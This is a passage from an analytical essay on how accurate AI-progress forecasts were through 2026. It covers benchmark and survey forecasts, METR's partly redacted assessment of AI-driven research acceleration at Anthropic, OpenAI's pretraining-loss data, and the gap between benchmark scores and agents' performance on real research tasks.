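Cotra's predictions for 2026 show a similar split between tidy and messy problems. In January, besides predicting a time horizon, she picked ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and a Claude model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But nobody had shown an AI planning a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish. She thought the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics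 roughly on schedule. She warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### Scales, anchors and wording

Todd's other explanation for his errors is that he read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equal. This can be checked against these surveys by converting the scores to the logistic scale and comparing the progress forecasters expected with the progress that occurred. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected 26% of the actual progress on MATH. Those in the 2024 survey expected 52% of the actual progress on Cybench, 73% on OSWorld, 99% on FrontierMath and 144% on SWE-bench Verified.

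The MATH forecast was therefore poor on any scale, and the Cybench forecast also missed whichever scale is used. The FrontierMath forecast shows that people could predict a huge rise from a tiny starting score. Linear thinking probably explains some of the individual errors, including Todd's, but it can't be the main reason the groups were wrong.

Many forecasters also kept their predictions too close to the current state of AI. A participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected that Hypermind lowered less informed people's forecasts by showing the current score next to the forecast. Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, another participant, thought this might have affected the MMLU result, but was 90% confident that the MATH score would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, someone told them it was pointless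 because the problems were too far beyond what AI could do. On Cybench, several respondents to the 2024 survey described how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating from the scores.

Out-of-date information made this worse. The organisers gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling that estimate gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual result. The old figure explains only a small part of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

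Other forecasts are hard to interpret because small changes in wording produce very different answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the median answer was 2042. It asked others when AI could automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, notes that the researchers who ran it can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If AI can do every task, it can presumably do every job, so at least one of the medians is a poor guide to what the respondents believe.

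*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario that combines prize-worthy novels, new cancer cures and superhuman programming. The essay argues that presenting such answers as probabilities requires especially careful framing, and notes that wording changed people's estimates in one of the institute's earlier surveys. The headline date of 2050 for human-level AI also assumes that it arrives before 2100, and allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the median to the late 2050s.

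Even when a benchmark is precise, the outcome of a forecast can depend on which scores the rules allow. The best MATH score that counted for June 2023 was 69.6%. GPT-4 scored 84.3% soon afterwards by running code, but the rules excluded such tools because many contest problems become easy with a calculator. That exclusion suits a forecaster interested in mathematical reasoning, but not one interested in what a user could get done with the model.

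Surveys may also miss people with inside knowledge. In 2024, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. Its researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics have underestimated how robust the surveys are, but even a well-run survey will reflect what outsiders know if the people who see unreleased models are missing. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public.

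The researchers' own answers suggest that their earlier forecasts were too late. Their median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Each revision moved the date earlier. A group that used all its information should revise its forecasts in both directions, because it would already have accounted for any predictable change. This evidence is weak, because there were only three revisions, one was only two years, and the samples differed, but it agrees with the benchmark results.

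The earlier rounds also contain forecasts that look reasonable now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download a language model and train it further without help. AI time horizons are now about a working week, so AI has probably reached both milestones early.

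### What people were surprised by

When people say AI surprised them, they may mean that they had thought an ability impossible, that it arrived earlier than they expected, or that they had not foreseen its consequences. A trend line could have prevented some surprises of the first two kinds, but it contains very little information about an ability's consequences.

*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) is mostly about abilities. Karnofsky writes that until about a decade earlier, anyone could list simple things that people could do and AI could not. One was deciding what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big. In a 2016 contest, the best AI systems barely beat chance on such problems. By 2019 AI systems had reached 90%, but critics suspected them of exploiting patterns in the questions. Researchers made a harder version,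 on which people scored 94%. A language model scored 96.1% on it in 2022.

Karnofsky concludes that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, and that policymakers should expect dangers they can't yet observe. That was useful advice 15 months before Mythos. Anyone who accepted it would have expected AI to pass more supposedly hard tests early, but wouldn't have known which ones or when. Repeatedly underestimating AI progress is itself a reason to raise one's forecasts.

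Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that the US government had been warned about AI's hacking abilities, but that many senior officials kept insisting such a thing would never happen. If his account is accurate, the ability itself surprised them, and AISI's published scores would have given them good reason to doubt their position. However, Mowshowitz neither names nor quotes these officials, so this is weaker evidence than a written forecast.

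On 2 April, an online commentator known as Tenobrus correctly concluded from public traces that Anthropic was searching open-source software for flaws without revealing that it had a more capable model. The inference succeeded because Anthropic had already built the model, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted Mythos a year earlier.

AISI was surprised by the timing. It knew AI could attack networks and was building harder ranges for that reason, but it expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026. LEAP's experts likewise thought AI would probably solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. People who foresaw a capability but expected it too late could still have been badly unprepared, because their defences might not have been ready in time.

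Mythos did not surprise everyone. Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The last point fits the general capability index, on which the best Claude models were close to the industry's trend line. It fits hacking less well, since Epoch's later estimate put Mythos seven months ahead there. Marcus and Miessler agree that people overreacted to Mythos, but Miessler thinks they should have been alarmed sooner, while Marcus thinks they should have been less alarmed.

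Mathematicians reacted to the Navier–Stokes result mainly by worrying about its consequences. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint letter warning that a race to solve famous problems could do lasting harm to their field. They wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding. FrontierMath had tracked whether AI could find answers, so its scores could not have shown how the profession would be affected or how its leading members would respond.

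*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, describes how forecasters predict a narrow quantity well but forget that people will react to it, and so imagine a world that doesn't make sense. The essay's example from the pandemic is a forecast in which hospitals fill with dying patients while everyone keeps going to restaurants. In AI, many people who expected rapid progress did not expect a chatbot to make the public and politicians suddenly take the subject seriously.

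People can also overestimate such reactions. Respondents to the 2024 survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate partly because forecasters didn't have as much good data to extrapolate from.

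## Company data on the pace of progress and on real work

The companies that build frontier models see results months before anyone else, but until 2026 they published very little about the speed of their own research. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released some internal data or let outsiders look at it. The data help show whether the trend lines changed slope again in 2026 and how well benchmark scores reflect performance on real work.

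### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

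The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. An analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4.

METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice the old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes its research roughly 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It is more confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

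Anthropic's staff reported far bigger gains in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The staff's figure is compatible with the smaller gains. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged, the whole would go 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

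Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can dispute the 1.9 because METR published the chart behind it, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes one disclosed conflict of interest: a member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and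 a colleague reviewed that person's work.

### Who had expected less

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi. They had good reasons, because each improvement takes more effort as research gets harder, so a company whose compute is not growing any faster would need a remarkable increase in something else to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range matches the low end of what would not surprise METR, so his forecast looks too low but could still turn out nearly right. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had complained that Anthropic seemed to be claiming a fourfold productivity gain without making clear what it meant or how it had run the survey.

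Anthropic's public statements were more conservative than its private estimates. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

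The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated research, which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles Anthropic's pace of progress. If that description is right, an estimate of 2 with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It is hard to forecast when such a threshold will be crossed if people with the internal data can't agree on whether it already has been.

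### A faster slope, a single jump or catching up

From Anthropic's released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising 13.6 points a year. Adding the jump to a normal year's growth gives 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old pace, without any lasting change in slope. An acceleration of 1.9 times would require about 26 points in a year, so the jump would account for roughly half of the extra growth.

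METR's chart includes three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, and they make the single-jump explanation much less convincing. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and adding newer models raised the figure to 1.9, according to Infobae. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The forecast for 2027 depends on which explanation is right. Growth would be about 14 points a year if Mythos was only a jump, 22 if it was a jump followed by a steeper slope, and 26 if the whole change was in the slope.

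The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. When the industry's best scores started rising faster in 2024, the change came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI helping with research, because the models of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's speedup may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

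Epoch AI's public index supports this view, because the trend line through the best reasoning models from any company predicted GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 almost exactly. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also supports it. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning that might rule out the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the details.

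Todd suggests that the two indices might disagree, even if the acceleration is real, because Anthropic's probably contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while the upper end of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. Progress could therefore have sped up in the skills most useful for AI research, and probably for hacking, without steepening Epoch's trend line. The evidence of acceleration is strong for Anthropic itself but weaker for the whole frontier, at least on benchmarks.

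### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is pretraining loss rather than benchmark scores. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the scaling laws, loss should fall more slowly over time if compute grows steadily, so the faster fall was not a continuation of the old trend.

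Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. At the old rate, the loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70; at the new rate, it would take less than five months. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what the model could do at that loss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

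Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon METR measured rose roughly a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to around six hours, because OpenAI was improving its models mainly through post-training and reasoning.

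Some of the bend may also come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token would understate progress across the change and make the early part of the line too flat. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on the same sample, divided into tokens the same way, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies' models can therefore be compared directly when the companies cooperate.

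gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts that the bend is real but thinks it has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it applied two years of accumulated human research at once and had plenty of unused compute to scale up with. The fitted lines imply a total fall of about 0.18 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.05 a year, only a third of the recent rate. If gw is right, the rate should drop back once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is driving the improvement, it should stay high or rise further, so another year of data would help to separate the two.

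Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

### When the cause of progress changes

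Kaplan says that better algorithms, rather than additional compute, have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. By contrast, Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that chips contributed more to growth than algorithms did. A forecaster who relied on compute would have been tracking the input that later became less important. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress too.

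Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had been rising steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

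Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so the situation may have changed after the October report. He may also have meant that AI contributes a great deal, which could be true even if the overall pace had not increased. The October statement is better evidence because it refers to a measured index, but it covers an earlier period.

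Trend lines are bad at predicting this kind of change because they relate capability to dates and leave out the causes. Suppose that researchers working alone would raise a company's index by 15 points a year, and that help from AI makes them 5% faster. The index would rise by 15.75 points, and the extra 0.75 would be too small to detect, since the 90% interval for a single score can be almost seven points wide, as it was when Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro. If AI's help later made research 70% faster, the index would rise by 25.5 points a year, but the early scores would look the same whether or not this happened.

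A forecaster could instead extrapolate the cause. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended Anthropic's data on AI's share of its research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This at least uses the relevant quantity, but it assumes that the last parts of the job will be no harder to automate than the first. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

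The cause of the recent acceleration is disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's finding that training compute did not accelerate at Anthropic doesn't directly contradict them, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But if Imas and Garicano are right, AI's share is probably smaller than 80%, and progress should slow when spending does.

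### Models that the public can't see

Public trend lines usually plot models by release date, though a company may have finished training a model months earlier. If every release came three months after training ended, the line would have the right slope but would be three months behind. At the recent pace of Anthropic's index, a three-month lag amounts to about seven points.

Changes in the delay are worse, because they alter the slope. Suppose a company releases one model a month after training it. A year later, it releases the next, which finished training three months earlier. The two models finished training ten months apart, but a chart of release dates would put them 12 months apart and make progress look a sixth slower than it was. If a company starts releasing models sooner, progress looks faster than it was. An analyst who adds unreleased models to a chart also has to date them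 the same way as the released ones. Otherwise the newest points would be too far to the left, and the line would look too steep.

Some models never appear on public charts. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit. Outsiders comparing 2026 with earlier years therefore see only released models, while the company's researchers are already working with a better one. This gap also delays public warning about dangerous abilities, as happened with Mythos.

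### What happens when researchers hand over their work

In September 2026 OpenAI published data on the research tasks its staff give to AI agents, which are much closer to real work than benchmarks are. It updated the figures in November with a revised method. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

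If the tasks took three hours on average, and success fell with task length as steeply as it did in METR's original data, METR's formula implies that the 50% time horizon rose from about 45 minutes in March to two and a half hours in October. It would have doubled every four months, which is close to METR's own rate, but it would still be much shorter than the working week or so that METR estimates for recent models on its tasks. The calculation is rough, because real work may not follow METR's curve and researchers may have been handing over different tasks by October.

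eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown substantially, so OpenAI can't say how much of the increase came from agents. eWeek adds that running agents for longer doesn't necessarily produce more science.

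### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate practical ability. Naam estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also says that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI, at the same success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than any of these forecasts implied.

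The arithmetic is right. Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 for Google, which fits the roughly eight hours that METR's results suggest for the best models at 80% success. *AI 2027* implied 120 hours by the end of 2026, or 450 times Naam's 16 minutes, so "more than 100" is conservative. However, the benchmark figures were converted from the Epoch index, at five points per doubling, rather than measured directly. An interval as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's would change the result by a factor of about 2.6, a large error but far too small to close the gap.

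A bigger part of the gap comes from METR's choice of human baseline, which METR had already acknowledged. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Naam says the gaps are "not a mere ten-fold", but if OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own experts would take, it makes sense to divide the gaps by ten, which leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1. The remainder could be larger, since ten is the upper end of the estimate. This correction doesn't make AI any more useful to an employer, who does have experts.

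The 80% standard also magnifies small problems. Some of the tasks researchers hand over are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools fail. The table shows the effect of adding a share of tasks that no model could complete, for a model with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
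|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.9 hours | 27 minutes |
| 15% | 3.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 2.8 hours | None, because success never exceeds 80% |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon is a fifth of its true length, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for this problem and says the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much. But the adjustment depends on an estimate of the share of impossible tasks, and in this example raising that share from 10% to 15% more than halves the measured 80% horizon.

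This sensitivity matters even more for Naam's claim about slow growth. June to October is only four months, about one doubling at METR's pace. If the model in the table could do tasks twice as long but the impossible share rose from 10% to 15%, its measured 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to 24. The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks is less sensitive to this problem and suggests growth about as fast as METR's. Naam's claim about how much AI can do now is therefore better supported than the claim that it is improving slowly.

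The mix of tasks can also change for reasons unrelated to impossible requests. Suppose agents did only the two kinds of work for which OpenAI's success rates are given above. If monitoring fell from 60% of the tasks to 30%, overall success would drop from 57% to 41%, even though the agents had become no worse at either kind. Such a shift is likely when models improve, because people start to delegate tasks they wouldn't have delegated before. But selection can also make the agents look better than they are, because researchers presumably keep the work they think AI will get wrong, which excludes it from the success rate.

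Missing context could explain many of the failures. A researcher asking for help knows what the project is for and what the team has already tried, but may mention little of it. A skilled contractor given the same message might also fail. METR writes instructions that a newcomer can follow, so its tests don't include this difficulty. A fair comparison would give OpenAI's tasks to people who see exactly what the agents see. Still, most jobs involve understanding vague requests, and an agent that can't do so will be less useful than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

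Success means different things in different data. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks completed without help, so an agent that needs one hint gets no credit even if it saves a researcher most of an afternoon. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. These could be the messier ones. Anthropic reported a much higher success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, which Tom's Hardware gives as 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This seems to contradict the idea that AI improves slowly at messy work, but Anthropic chose the tasks and has released much less detail than OpenAI, which is one of Naam's complaints.

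Earlier data also showed large differences between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, while those for mathematics were fairly similar to software. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmarks and company research are therefore about as large as the gap METR found between computer-use and software tests.

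For dangerous capabilities, the gap between benchmark scores and real performance should depend on how closely the harmful work resembles a benchmark. Much of hacking resembles one quite closely, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked and can try again elsewhere if it hasn't. Making a biological weapon is more like OpenAI's research tasks, with long delays, unclear results and steps that people must do by hand. Company research data therefore give more reason to doubt forecasts of biological danger based on written tests than to doubt AISI's results on cyber ranges.
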